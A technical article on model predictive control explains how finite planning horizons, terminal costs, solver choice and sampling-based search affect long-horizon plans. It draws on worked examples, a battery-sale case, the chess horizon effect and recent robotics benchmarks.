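# Finite planning horizons in long-horizon control: why truncated optimisation can give short-sighted and unsafe plans, and what corrects it

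## Planning over a moving window

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, steers a system by planning repeatedly. A computer uses a model of the system to find the actions that best meet a chosen objective over a limited period, carries out the first step, measures the system's new state, and plans again. Each plan usually covers only a small part of the task, such as a few seconds of a long drive or a day of a heating season. The calculation leaves out everything after the plan ends unless the designer adds something to represent it.

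Grüne (2015), in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, credits the first formulation of model predictive control (MPC) to A. I. Propoi in 1963 and notes that others have often rediscovered it. Industry took up the method in the mid-1970s, and Grüne cites a 2005 count of more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany alone. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain that chemical engineers were among the first users because they could write temperature limits and other safety constraints directly into the optimisation, and because their processes moved slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives examples including four-legged robots, a quadrotor and miniature racing cars.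 Engineers also use MPC for automated driving and for balancing power grids.

The model can be learned from data instead of derived from physics, as in one of Lee's examples, a robot that cuts food. Planners built on world models (learned models that predict the next state, often in compressed form, from the current state and an action) run the same loop. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes this loop in reinforcement learning terms. At each step, the planner searches an approximate model for the action sequence with the lowest cost over a finite horizon, then searches again from the next state. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, finds nearly the same architecture in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which searches several moves ahead and uses a trained neural network to score the positions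 where the search stops.

### The control problem

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At each step the system has a state $x(t)$ and the controller chooses an input $u(t)$. The dynamics $f$ give the next state:

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).$$

The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Joint angles alone are not enough for a robot arm, because an arm in the same pose but moving at a different speed will end up somewhere else. Lee adds two less obvious cases. The state should include a motor's temperature if the motor delivers less torque when hot, and the previous input if the objective penalises abrupt changes of input.

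Constraints keep the state in an allowed set $X$ (clear of the wall, under the speed limit) and the input in a permitted set $U$ (no more torque than the motor can produce). Each step has a stage cost $\ell(x,u) \ge 0$, commonly the squared distance from a target plus a multiple of the squared effort. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost, which only changes the sign.

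The problem that the designer would like to solve is then

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \ell(x(t), u(t))$$

over all input sequences that respect the dynamics and the constraints at every step. An infinite sum may look extravagant for a robot that has to cross a room, but it covers finite tasks too: on finishing, the system enters a state where it can rest at no cost. Bertsekas assumes a resting state of this kind, since without one the total may be infinite whatever the controller does. The other usual device is a discount factor, which shrinks the weight of distant costs. Most MPC designs do without it.

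The value function $V(x)$, or cost-to-go, is the lowest total cost obtainable from state $x$ onward. States that look alike can have very different values. For a vehicle two metres from an obstacle, $V$ may be much higher if the vehicle is moving towards the obstacle than if it is moving away. If no permitted inputs keep the constraints satisfied forever, the state is non-viable and $V$ is infinite.

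The value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(x) = \min_{u \in U} \big\{ \ell(x,u) + V(f(x,u)) \big\}.$$

The lowest total achievable from a state equals the amount one step adds plus the lowest total achievable from the next state, with the step chosen to minimise this sum. To see why, suppose an optimal path passed through some later state but did not follow the best continuation from there. Switching to the best continuation would lower the total without changing the earlier part of the path, so the original path could not have been optimal.

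A controller that has $V$ only needs to look one step ahead. It tries each input, adds the cost of the step to the value of the state it leads to, and chooses the input with the smallest sum. Because $V$ already includes all future costs, this rule isn't short-sighted. A robot following it will spend extra energy now to reach a state from which the rest of the task takes little energy.

### The loop

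MPC is what engineers do when they lack $V$. At time $t$ the controller solves a problem over $N$ steps, where $N$ is the planning horizon:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N),$$

starting from $x_0 = x(t)$, with $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)$, every $x_i$ in $X$, every $u_i$ in $U$, and the last state $x_N$ in a terminal set $X_f$. Subscripts mark predictions, and brackets mark what really happens. The terminal cost $V_f$ is a price on the last predicted state. Some designs leave out the terminal cost, the terminal set or both. The loop then runs as follows.

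1. Measure the current state, or estimate it from sensor readings.
2. Solve the $N$-step problem from that state, which gives inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$.
3. Apply $u_0$ and discard the rest.
4. Wait one time step, move the window forward by one, and return to the first step.

Throwing away $N-1$ optimised inputs lets each new measurement correct the plan, though Gammelli and colleagues concede that it looks wasteful. Replanning can also change the plan when the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the system. For example, suppose a point on a line follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, with a stage cost of $x^2 + u^2$ and no constraints. If $N = 2$, there is no terminal cost and the point starts at $x = 1$, the optimal plan is to move by $-0.5$ and then stay put, because a second move would take effort and bring no saving within the window. One step later the point is at 0.5, as predicted,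 but the new plan moves it by $-0.25$ instead of leaving it there. The plan changes because the window now includes a step that the earlier plan left out.

So the path an MPC controller follows may not match any of the plans it made, and whether a design is good or safe depends on the path it actually follows.

### Steps, seconds and horizons

People use "horizon" for several different things, and a claim that a longer one helps can mean different things accordingly.

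The task horizon is the length of the whole job, which may be infinite. The planning horizon $N$ is the number of steps in each plan. With a time step of $h$ seconds, each plan covers a window of $Nh$ seconds, so $h = 0.1$ s and $N = 20$ give a two-second window. Doubling $N$ to 40 at the same step extends the window to four seconds. Halving $h$ with $N = 20$ shortens it to one second, so keeping the two-second window with the finer step also takes 40 steps. This describes the same two seconds in more detail but does not extend the plan further into the future. Lee warns against confusing this refinement with a longer window. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop, so no two-second plan can contain the whole manoeuvre, however small the time step.

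The designer separately chooses how many inputs to execute before replanning. Standard MPC executes one. Executing five saves computation, but in the example above the controller would act on old information for half a second. This number differs from the control horizon, which is the number of inputs that the optimiser may choose independently. After those inputs, the plan might hold the last one constant, which makes the optimisation problem smaller but rules out some manoeuvres.

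When a task has a fixed deadline, the window need not slide. The controller can plan to the deadline at every step, so $N$ shrinks by one each time and no part of the task is cut off. If the task is too long for that, the controller has to truncate its plan.

### What a perfect ending would do

How much does the cut-off cost? It depends entirely on what the designer puts at the end of the window. Suppose the terminal cost is the true value function, $V_f = V$, and the plan must end in a viable state. Then for every $N \ge 1$

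$$V(x) = \min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \Big\{ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V(x_N) \Big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

With $N = 1$ this is the Bellman equation. The case $N = 2$ follows from replacing the $V$ on the right-hand side by its own Bellman expression, and repeating the substitution gives longer windows. The first input of the minimising plan, which is the one MPC applies, therefore attains the minimum in the Bellman equation. The stage cost at each step then equals the decrease in $V$ over that step, so the total cost never exceeds $V(x(0))$, however long the controller runs. $V(x(0))$ is by definition the lowest total cost any controller can achieve over the infinite horizon. This controller is therefore optimal for the infinite-horizon problem, whatever the window length.

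Lee derives the value function for systems like the point on a line. For the point with both cost weights equal to one, it is $V(x) = p x^2$, where $p$ is the positive solution of $p = 1 + p/(1+p)$, the golden ratio (about 1.618). The table gives the first input from $x = 1$ and the total cost the controller accumulates when it replans at every step.

| Planning horizon and ending | First input | Total cost paid |
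|---|---|---|
| $N = 1$, no terminal cost | 0 | infinite |
| $N = 2$, no terminal cost | −0.500 | 1.667 |
| $N = 3$, no terminal cost | −0.600 | 1.619 |
| $N = 1$, terminal cost $10x^2$ | −0.909 | 1.842 |
| $N = 3$, terminal cost $10x^2$ | −0.624 | 1.618 |
| Any $N$, terminal cost $1.618x^2$ | −0.618 | 1.618 |

In the first row the controller never moves. Effort adds to the cost immediately, but its benefit arrives one step after the window closes, so the lowest-cost one-step plan is always to do nothing. A terminal cost that is much too steep makes the controller rush to the target instead, at a total cost about 14 per cent higher than necessary. With a three-step window, both errors nearly disappear. Such a short window is enough here because this system is very easy to control, with no walls to hit and no momentum to shed.

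If the model and optimiser are perfect, truncation does harm only when the objective or constraints at the end of the window are wrong or missing. The objective may rank final states wrongly, so that a plan scores well because its bad effects come after the window ends. The constraints may allow a final state from which the system cannot avoid violating a constraint later. A longer window often helps because it moves these faults further from the current decision, but it does not directly correct them.

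The identity's condition is stronger than necessary. Adding a constant to the terminal cost changes no plan, since only differences between final states matter. The terminal cost also doesn't always have to match the true value across the whole state space. *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control* (Hu and Linnemann, 2002) presents a scheme for constrained nonlinear systems that is optimal over the infinite horizon, from a certain set of starting states, when its terminal cost equals the true value in a neighbourhood of the target. The simplest case is Lee's linear-quadratic one, with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no constraints. There, $V$ is quadratic and can be found by solving a standard matrix equation (the Riccati equation), and MPC with that terminal cost reproduces the infinite-horizon controller for any $N \ge 1$.

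Outside such cases $V$ is usually impractical to compute, because $V(x)$ is the optimal value of the original infinite-horizon problem started at $x$. Knowing the function therefore means having solved that problem from every state the plan might end in. With constraints or nonlinear dynamics, $V$ generally has no simple formula, and it can have corners even in easy problems. For example, the shortest time to reach a target at 0 on a line at unit top speed is $|x|$, which has a kink at the target. Tabulating $V$ on a grid works only for small systems. At 100 points per coordinate, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 entries, and a drone with twelve (position, orientation and the rates of both) needs $10^{24}$.

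MPC avoids this by optimising only from the states that the system visits, using a substitute for $V$ that is easier to compute at the end of each plan. If the substitute is poor, the obvious remedy is a longer window, which takes more computing time.

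## The computing cost of a longer horizon

How much computing time a longer horizon adds depends on the planning method. The most obvious method is to try every possible plan, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the horizon. People often say the same of planning in general, but with most methods used in practice the time grows far more slowly. Some of these methods work only when the state has few variables, and others may miss the best plan.

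### Trying every sequence or every state

If a controller can choose among $b$ actions at each step, there are $b^N$ sequences of $N$ actions. With $b = 5$, that is about 10 million sequences at $N = 10$ and about $10^{14}$ at $N = 20$. A computer that scores a billion sequences a second would need a hundredth of a second for the shorter horizon and 26 hours for the longer one.

Much of that work is repetition, because different sequences often lead to the same state and share the same best continuation from it. Dynamic programming avoids the repetition by applying the Bellman equation backwards. It finds the lowest cost from every state with one step to go, uses those values to find the lowest cost with two steps to go, and continues until it reaches the full horizon. Each extra step of horizon adds one sweep over the states. With 1,000 states and five actions, a 20-step plan takes 100,000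 evaluations instead of about $10^{14}$.

As with tabulating the value function, the computation still grows exponentially, but with the number of state variables instead of the horizon. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a grid with 50 points per variable has about $6 \times 10^{23}$ cells. Doubling $N$ would only double the work, but no computer can finish even one sweep of that grid. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

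### Solvers that use derivatives

Most MPC software avoids both kinds of enumeration by improving a single plan. The solver starts with a guess for the whole trajectory. It approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost function as quadratic near that guess, solves this simpler problem exactly, updates the guess, and repeats. Interior-point solvers, a common type, handle constraints by adding a term to the cost function that rises steeply near each limit, so every iteration still has this form. The solver ends with a plan that no small change improves, though a very different plan might be better.

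The cost of one iteration depends on how the solver arranges the algebra. Suppose the state has $n$ variables and the input has $m$, and the approximate dynamics are $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$. One option is to eliminate the states by substitution. The second predicted state becomes

$$x_2 = A^2 x_0 + AB\,u_0 + B\,u_1,$$

and in general each state depends on every earlier input. This leaves $Nm$ unknowns, each of which interacts with all the others. Solving such a dense system takes work proportional to $(Nm)^3$, so doubling the horizon multiplies the work by eight.

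The other option keeps the states as unknowns and uses the fact that each step involves only its neighbours. With stage cost $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, the solver starts from the terminal cost matrix $P_N$ and works backwards:

$$K_k = -(R + B^\top P_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^\top P_{k+1} A, \qquad P_k = Q + A^\top P_{k+1} A + A^\top P_{k+1} B K_k.$$

In the Riccati recursion, $x^\top P_k x$ is the lowest cost from step $k$ to the end of the window, and the best input is $u_k = K_k x_k$. The matrices at each step stay the same size however long the horizon is, so the total work is roughly $N(n+m)^3$ for $N$ steps, $n$ states and $m$ inputs. *Fast System Level Synthesis* (2024) gives the same linear growth in $N$.

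For the point on a line, where all the matrices equal one, the recursion is $P_k = 1 + P_{k+1}/(1+P_{k+1})$. Starting from zero (no terminal cost), it gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.6 and so on. The first input from $x = 1$ is $-P_1/(1+P_1)$, which matches the earlier table for windows of one, two and three steps. Each extra step in the window requires applying the recursion once more.

For a drone with 12 state variables and four inputs, the formulas give about 82,000 units of work per iteration for the sparse form and 512,000 for the dense form at $N = 20$. At $N = 100$, they give about 410,000 and 64 million. The dense form needs less work below about eight steps, although these counts ignore constant factors. *Controlling the level of sparsity in MPC* (2014) notes that engineers usually choose the dense form for short horizons and the sparse form for long ones, and argues that the fastest choice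 may lie in between. The solver in Frison and Diehl's *HPIPM* (2020) allows such a compromise because it can eliminate the states within blocks of steps, which leaves a shorter chain of larger problems.

### Spreading the horizon over many processors

The Riccati recursion has to finish step $k+1$ before it can start step $k$, so extra processors are little help with a long horizon. Zhang, Lin and Grammatico (2025), in *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs*, explain a way round this. Let $C_{i,k}(x, y)$ be the lowest cost of getting from state $x$ at step $i$ to state $y$ at step $k$. Two neighbouring stretches, which meet at a step $j$ in between, combine by choosing the best state $z$ in which to meet:

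$$C_{i,k}(x, y) = \min_{z} \big[ C_{i,j}(x, z) + C_{j,k}(z, y) \big].$$

The grouping of the joins does not affect the answer, so processors can join many pairs at once. Eight one-step pieces become four, then two, then one, and a second pass of the same length recovers the values at every step. A 1,000-step horizon takes about ten rounds in each direction instead of 1,000 steps in sequence. The total arithmetic does not shrink, but the running time grows only with $\log N$ if there are enough processors. The idea predates current GPUs. *A Parallel Riccati Factorization Algorithm with Applications to Model Predictive Control* (2014) describes a method with logarithmic growth that was faster than a serial solver from $N = 9$ upward in its tests.

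Another approach cuts the horizon into pieces, solves them at the same time, and repeats until neighbouring pieces match where they meet. Zhang, Bravo-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Dynamic Programming for Conic Linear Quadratic Control*, do this on ordinary multi-core processors. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming*, run their parallel solver on a GPU small enough to fit on a robot. It computed more than 100 plans a second in batches, 4.1 times as fast as a parallel solver on the CPU, and used 51 per cent less energy.

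In *CUDAMPC*, Akbari and Greeff (2026) measured how such hardware affects the achievable horizon length. They built a solver that runs entirely on the GPU and compared it with two established CPU packages, CasADi and acados. The table gives the longest horizon each could handle on a laptop within the time between control updates.

| System (state variables, inputs) | Time step | CasADi | acados | CUDAMPC |
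|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2, 1) | 0.01 s | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Pole balanced on a cart (4, 2) | 0.01 s | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Car parking among obstacles (4, 2) | 0.1 s | 15 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Truck reversing a trailer (6, 2) | 0.1 s | 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadcopter carrying a pole (17, 4) | 0.01 s | none | 60 | 600 |
| Ten agents avoiding each other (40, 20) | 0.1 s | none | none | 100 |

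The parking car's planning window grows from 6 seconds with acados to 100 seconds. For the ten agents, CUDAMPC took 28 milliseconds per plan and CasADi took about 4.5 seconds, while acados stopped after 3.5 seconds without finding a plan that met the constraints.

A solver can still be slow even if its computing time grows only logarithmically with the horizon. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds* (Fang and Chou, 2026) also uses parallel joins, in a solver for the harder problem of planning under disturbances. When Akbari and Greeff ran this solver on the truck and the quadcopter, it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds at $N = 100$ and ran out of GPU memory at longer horizons.

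### Planners that sample

Planners built on learned world models often use no derivatives. They draw many input sequences at random, run each through the model, and move towards the ones that score well. In the cross-entropy method (CEM), one plan takes these steps:

1. Choose a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution for every input in the plan, centred on zero or on the previous plan.
2. Draw $S$ complete sequences from it.
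3. Predict the outcome of each sequence and compute its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest few, called the elites, and reset the mean and spread of the distribution to theirs.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then execute the mean or the best sequence found.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses every sample instead of a set of elites. As Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026), in *Soft MPCritic*, set it out, the planner adds random noise $\epsilon^{(s)}$ to its current plan to make each sample $s$, computes the cost $J^{(s)}$, and shifts the plan by a weighted average of the noise:

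$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \frac{\sum_s w^{(s)} \epsilon_t^{(s)}}{\sum_s w^{(s)}}, \qquad w^{(s)} = \exp\!\big(-J^{(s)}/\lambda\big).$$

The full weights also contain a term for control effort. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average is weighted towards low-cost samples. With $\lambda = 1$, three samples with costs of 10, 11 and 15 get about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the weight. After applying the first input, the planner moves the rest of the plan forward one step and uses it as the next starting point.

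For a fixed number of samples, both methods run $N$ model steps per sequence, so doubling the horizon doubles the computation. The same number of samples also covers the possible plans less well as the horizon grows, because a plan for a system with $m$ inputs is a point in a space of $d = Nm$ dimensions. Suppose a good plan needs every input at every step to fall in the correct half of its range. With two inputs, about one random sequence in a thousand qualifies at $N = 5$, and about one in a million at $N = 10$. Banker and colleagues warn that the number of samples MPPI needs depends on the horizon in this way, and that the estimate soon becomes infeasible as the horizon grows.

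Repeated rounds help only if the first samples give some indication of which way to move. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, estimate when they stop doing so. Suppose the distribution has spread $\sigma$ in each dimension and its centre misses the best plan by about the same amount. The two contributions add up to a typical squared distance of $2\sigma^2$ per dimension, so nearly all samples lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ from the best plan. If the cost distinguishes better from worse only within a distance $\rho$ of that plan, the search gets useful information only while

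$$d < \frac{\rho^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 3$, the limit is 18 dimensions, or nine steps for a system with two inputs. He et al. derive the limit for plans made of subgoals, but the same geometry applies to plans made of inputs. A better starting guess allows a smaller $\sigma$ and so a longer plan.

### Failure with a perfect model

A planner that uses a learned model may fail because the model is inaccurate. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMWM* by replacing the learned predictor with the simulator, so that every prediction of the dynamics was exact. They kept the rest of the planner unchanged, including its CEM budget of 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and its objective of minimising the distance between the predicted final image and the goal image in the model's compressed representation. In one task an agent had to pass through a doorway to a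 goal in the next room, and in the other a robot had to move a block.

The perfect model raised success on the block task only from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent, and success on the doorway task was slightly lower with it, at 85.5 per cent against 87.7. In 86 of the 87 failed doorway episodes and 127 of the 139 failed block episodes, the planner sampled no sequence that reached the goal either time it planned. When the samples did include a successful sequence, the cost nearly always ranked a successful one first. Most episodes therefore failed because the search did not find a good plan.

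Gao and colleagues also prove a worst-case version. They assume that every input is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the successful plans form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and that the cost is the same everywhere outside it. After $q$ samples, the planner's average chance of outputting a successful plan is at most $(q+1)\,c_d\,\varepsilon^d$, where $c_d$ is the volume of a unit ball in $d$ dimensions. With 9,000 samples and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this is about 2 per cent for $d = 10$ and $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for $d = 20$. A more accurate model does not change the bound. Real costs usually decrease towards the goal, which makes the search much easier, so the experiment is better evidence about practical planners than the theorem is.

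More computation of the same kind did not help much either. In smaller tests with the learned model, going from 30 to 60 rounds raised success from 66 to 68 per cent on the block task and left it at 90 per cent on the doorway task. This is probably because CEM narrows its distribution after each round, so later rounds mostly refine what the first ones found. Starting the search from a similar recorded demonstration helped far more, raising success to 88.3 per cent on the block task and 98.2 per cent on the doorway task. On a task with a jointed arm, however, the same change lowered success from 83.2 to 64.8 per cent, because the retrieved demonstrations were a poor guide. Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of sequences per round, so their results do not show how far a much larger sample would close the gap.

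Longer tasks make the problem worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used CEM with a learned model called LeWorldModel (LeWM) to push a T-shaped block to a target pose. The success rate was 94.0 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away, 52.7 per cent at 50 steps and 18.0 per cent at 75. The drop could come from harder search, but also from prediction errors, which build up over a longer plan.

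### Predicting a whole sequence at once

Predicting the outcome of each sampled action sequence faster also reduces planning time. LeWM predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so evaluating a five-step sequence takes five successive model calls. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) trained a model to predict all the resulting states in one pass from the current state and the whole action sequence. With the same CEM budget, prediction time fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds. Total planning time fell proportionally less, from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds, because encoding images and scoring candidates still take time. Average success on four tasks rose from 85.8 to 90.5 per cent. *PACE-WM* (2026) similarly predicts in parallel and adds a memory of past actions.

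*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a better starting point. A small network first proposes a plan, and CEM then searches close to it, predicting only the final state of each candidate. With $S$ candidates of $N$ steps in each of $I$ rounds, step-by-step scoring takes $(SI + 1)N$ model calls, while their method takes $N + SI$ model calls plus $N$ calls to the proposal network. For their settings of 64 candidates, two rounds and five steps (each a block of five actions), step-by-step scoring takes 645 model calls, while their method takes 133 plus five calls to the proposal network.

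Zhang and colleagues' planner takes 10.9 milliseconds per plan, compared with about 730 for LeWM and 390 for Gao and Xu's model on the same hardware. Most of the saving comes from searching less. When they put step-by-step prediction back into their planner, it still took only 20.5 milliseconds. When they removed the proposal and kept the search budget the same, average success dropped from 96.3 to 68.2 per cent.

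### When the cost really is exponential

Computation grows exponentially with the horizon when a planner must be certain of finding the best plan and cannot rule out or merge alternatives. This can happen with discrete decisions. A walking robot that chooses between two footholds at each of $N$ steps has $2^N$ combinations, and good algorithms can often, but not always, discard most of them early. Uncertainty can have the same effect. A car that prepares a separate response for each thing another driver might do needs a branching plan, and if the other driver has two options at every step, the plan has $2^N$ possible endings. Planners of this kind usually allow only a few branching points.

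Outside such cases, computing cost grows exponentially with $N$ only if the planner must guarantee a plan close to the global optimum. A Riccati-based solver does work proportional to $N$ per iteration because it looks only for a locally optimal plan. A sampling planner with a fixed budget also does work proportional to $N$, but its chance of finding a good plan may fall as $N$ grows, exponentially in the worst case.

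### Planning against the clock

A controller that updates 20 times a second has at most 50 milliseconds to produce each plan, and must also read its sensors in that time. Suppose one iteration of a Riccati-based solver takes 0.1 milliseconds per step of the horizon. In 50 milliseconds it can run ten iterations at $N = 50$, five at $N = 100$ or one at $N = 500$. A sampling planner limited to 10,000 model steps can try 1,000 sequences of ten steps or 500 sequences of twenty, although the longer sequences have twice as many dimensions to search. To reduce the computation, the designer can simplify the model or plan in coarser time steps. Searching for subgoals first can reduce it further, and He et al. report about 44 times fewer model evaluations at equal success.

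If the controller misses its deadline, conditions change while it is still planning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with time limits that covered both planning and acting. In their block task, the limit was 1.25 seconds and each action took 0.05 seconds. LeWM took about 0.76 seconds to plan, which left time for nine actions, while Fast-JEPA left time for 24. The limit reduced LeWM's success rate on this task from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. Across four tasks with limits, LeWM succeeded 12 per cent of the time and Fast-JEPA 88 per cent. Zhang and colleagues chose the limits themselves, and looser ones would narrow the gap.

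A longer horizon can also be a bad use of the available time. On the pendulum, Akbari and Greeff found that CasADi tracked the target more closely with 100 steps than CUDAMPC did with 1,000 (an error of 0.860 against 0.986). They suspect that CasADi's more precise optimisation mattered more than the extra lookahead, though their tests do not separate the two effects. In their test with ten agents, a third solver, Primal-Dual iLQR, used the same 100-step horizon as CUDAMPC and was slightly faster, at 26 milliseconds per plan. But when its collision penalties were high enough to keep the agents apart, the agents blocked one another and stopped, because the solver had converged to a poor local optimum.

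## What it means for a plan to be only locally optimal

In the last section's test with ten agents, one solver stopped at a plan that no small change could improve, and the agents blocked one another. Engineers call such a plan locally optimal. They often use the same term for a plan that is the best possible over a short window but a poor start to the whole task. A better optimiser could have found a better plan for the ten agents, but it cannot improve a plan that is already the best in its window.

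### Three faults and how to tell them apart

Let $f$ be the real dynamics, $\hat f$ the planner's model of them, and $J_N(\mathbf{u}; \hat f)$ the cost that the model predicts for a plan $\mathbf{u}$ of $N$ inputs, including any terminal cost. A solver local optimum is a plan $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ that no small change improves even though

$$J_N(\hat{\mathbf{u}}; \hat f) > \min_{\mathbf{u}} J_N(\mathbf{u}; \hat f).$$

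Truncation error is the loss that remains when the model is exact ($\hat f = f$) and the optimiser finds the true minimum at every step. It equals the total cost the controller incurs minus $V(x(0))$, the lowest possible total cost. Model error is the difference between $\hat f$ and $f$, and it can make a bad plan look good.

Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres east, and its solver gets stuck in a local optimum. Halfway along, a thin wall runs from 1 metre south of the direct line to 4 metres north of it. The best route passes the southern end and is 10.2 metres long. A solver that starts with a route round the northern end will shorten it until it bends tightly round that end, at 12.8 metres, and then stop, because any small change would make the route longer or take it through the wall. Starting the solver from a southern route helps, but a longer horizon does not, because both routes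 already fit within the current one.

| Fault | What is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation error | The best plan for the window is a poor start to the task | Lengthen the horizon |
| Solver local optimum | The same window contains a better plan | Restart the optimiser from different plans and compare predicted costs |
| Model error | The real outcome differs from the predicted one | Plan with a perfect simulator |

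All three tests can give misleading results. A longer horizon also makes the search harder and the predictions less accurate, so a planner with a truncation problem may not improve when $N$ grows. Several restarts may end at the same poor plan. A perfect simulator is available only for simulated tasks. If the planner still fails with one, the cause could be the horizon, the search or how the planner scores plans.

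### Selling the battery too early

A battery holds 1 MWh, and its owner can sell the energy in any of the next three hours. The prices are 30, 25 and 90 per MWh, and no later price is higher than 90. The battery loses no energy while it waits and can discharge completely within an hour.

A planner with a two-hour horizon can sell the energy now for 30, sell it in the next hour for 25, or keep it and earn nothing within the horizon. It sells for 30 and gives up 60. The prices are exact and the planner has compared every option (splitting the sale cannot beat selling everything at the better price), so the whole loss is truncation error.

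Suppose the designer now values any energy left at the end of the window at 50. In the first hour, keeping the energy is worth more than selling it for 30, so the planner waits. In the second hour, its window includes the price of 90, so it waits again to sell at that price.

| Window | Value of leftover energy | What the planner does | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | Sells in the first hour | 30 |
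| 2 hours | 50 | Sells in the third hour | 90 |
| 2 hours | 100 | Never sells | 0 |
| 3 hours | 0 | Sells in the third hour | 90 |

Any value between 30 and 90 gives the right decision here, so the designer needs to know only whether the true value of stored energy is above today's price and below the best price to come.

Early chess programs had the same fault, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. They searched to a limited depth and then evaluated the position, largely by counting material. Suppose the opponent has trapped the program's bishop, worth about three pawns, and will capture it on the last move of the search. If the program first gives away a pawn with a threat that the opponent has to answer, the capture is delayed until just after the search ends, and the program counts a loss of one pawn instead of three. So it gives away the pawn, loses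 the bishop anyway, and ends up about four pawns down.

Berliner also described the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a small gain within its search depth and spoils a larger one later. Selling the battery at 30 is an example. Chess programs reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until no major captures remain, then evaluates the position.

### When the way to the goal leads away from it

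Many planners score a plan by how close it ends to the goal. This fails when the route has to lead away from the goal first. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west at each step, or wait. The goal is two squares to the east. A wall fills the square in between, along with the three squares north of it and the three south of it. The shortest route is four steps north, two east and four south.

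The robot starts 2 squares from the goal, but the route around the wall takes ten steps. Along that route, its straight-line distance to the goal rises to about 4.5 and does not fall below 2 until the ninth step. A planner with a horizon of seven steps or fewer therefore gets its best score by keeping the robot where it is, even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search. Going round the wall ties with staying put at a horizon of eight steps and scores better only once the horizon reaches nine.

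If the score is the number of steps still needed, it starts at 10 and falls by one with each step along the route, so even a one-step planner goes round the wall. This score is the value function for a task with a penalty of one per step.

He et al. state the general rule that a planner scoring plans by distance to the goal stalls at any state from which it cannot reach a state closer to the goal within its horizon. They also tested detours on a real robot arm, which in one task had to move a cup out of the way before it could open a drawer. The distance-based planner opened the drawer in 3 of 20 trials but succeeded in 13 of 20 at stacking cups, which needs no detour. Their own planner, which learns from practice to choose intermediate goals, opened the drawer in 12 of 20 trials and stacked the cups in 14.

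### Testing planners that use learned representations

Planners built on world models usually measure distance between compressed (latent) representations, which may have little to do with how long the journey takes.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) varied the model, the search and the horizon separately. Their planner used CEM to control a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects. The planner looked five steps ahead, while an expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. In one experiment, they gave the planner a moving target taken from an expert's run, always a fixed number of steps ahead of the arm's current position.

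When the planner used the simulator instead of the learned model, it succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with the target five steps ahead and 41 per cent with the target twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 per cent at twenty steps, so perfect prediction barely helped with distant targets. The comparison is not exact, because the simulator version measured distance using the true positions of the hand and objects. On three tasks where the planner failed all 60 attempts, it failed all 60 again when it searched ten times as many candidate plans.

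On eight tasks with the target twenty steps ahead, extending the planning horizon from five steps to twenty raised success with the learned model from 17 to 37 per cent. This used four times as much computation, so Alrasheed and colleagues also ran the longer plans with a quarter of the candidates, and success was still 29 per cent. With the simulator, the same change at equal computation raised success from 4 to 46 per cent. Searching fewer candidates, however, lowered success with the learned model on the drawer-opening task from 100 to 75 per cent.

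When the arm had to close a drawer with the target twenty steps away, about three quarters of random five-step plans scored better than the expert's next five steps. With twenty-step plans, the expert's actions beat every random alternative. Detours explain only part of this failure, because the distance to the target fell almost steadily along most expert runs. The wider problem was that five steps made little difference to the score. The best random plan scored 40 per cent below the average (lower is better) when the target was five steps away, but only 7 per cent below it at twenty steps, where a small error in the score can change which plan is chosen.

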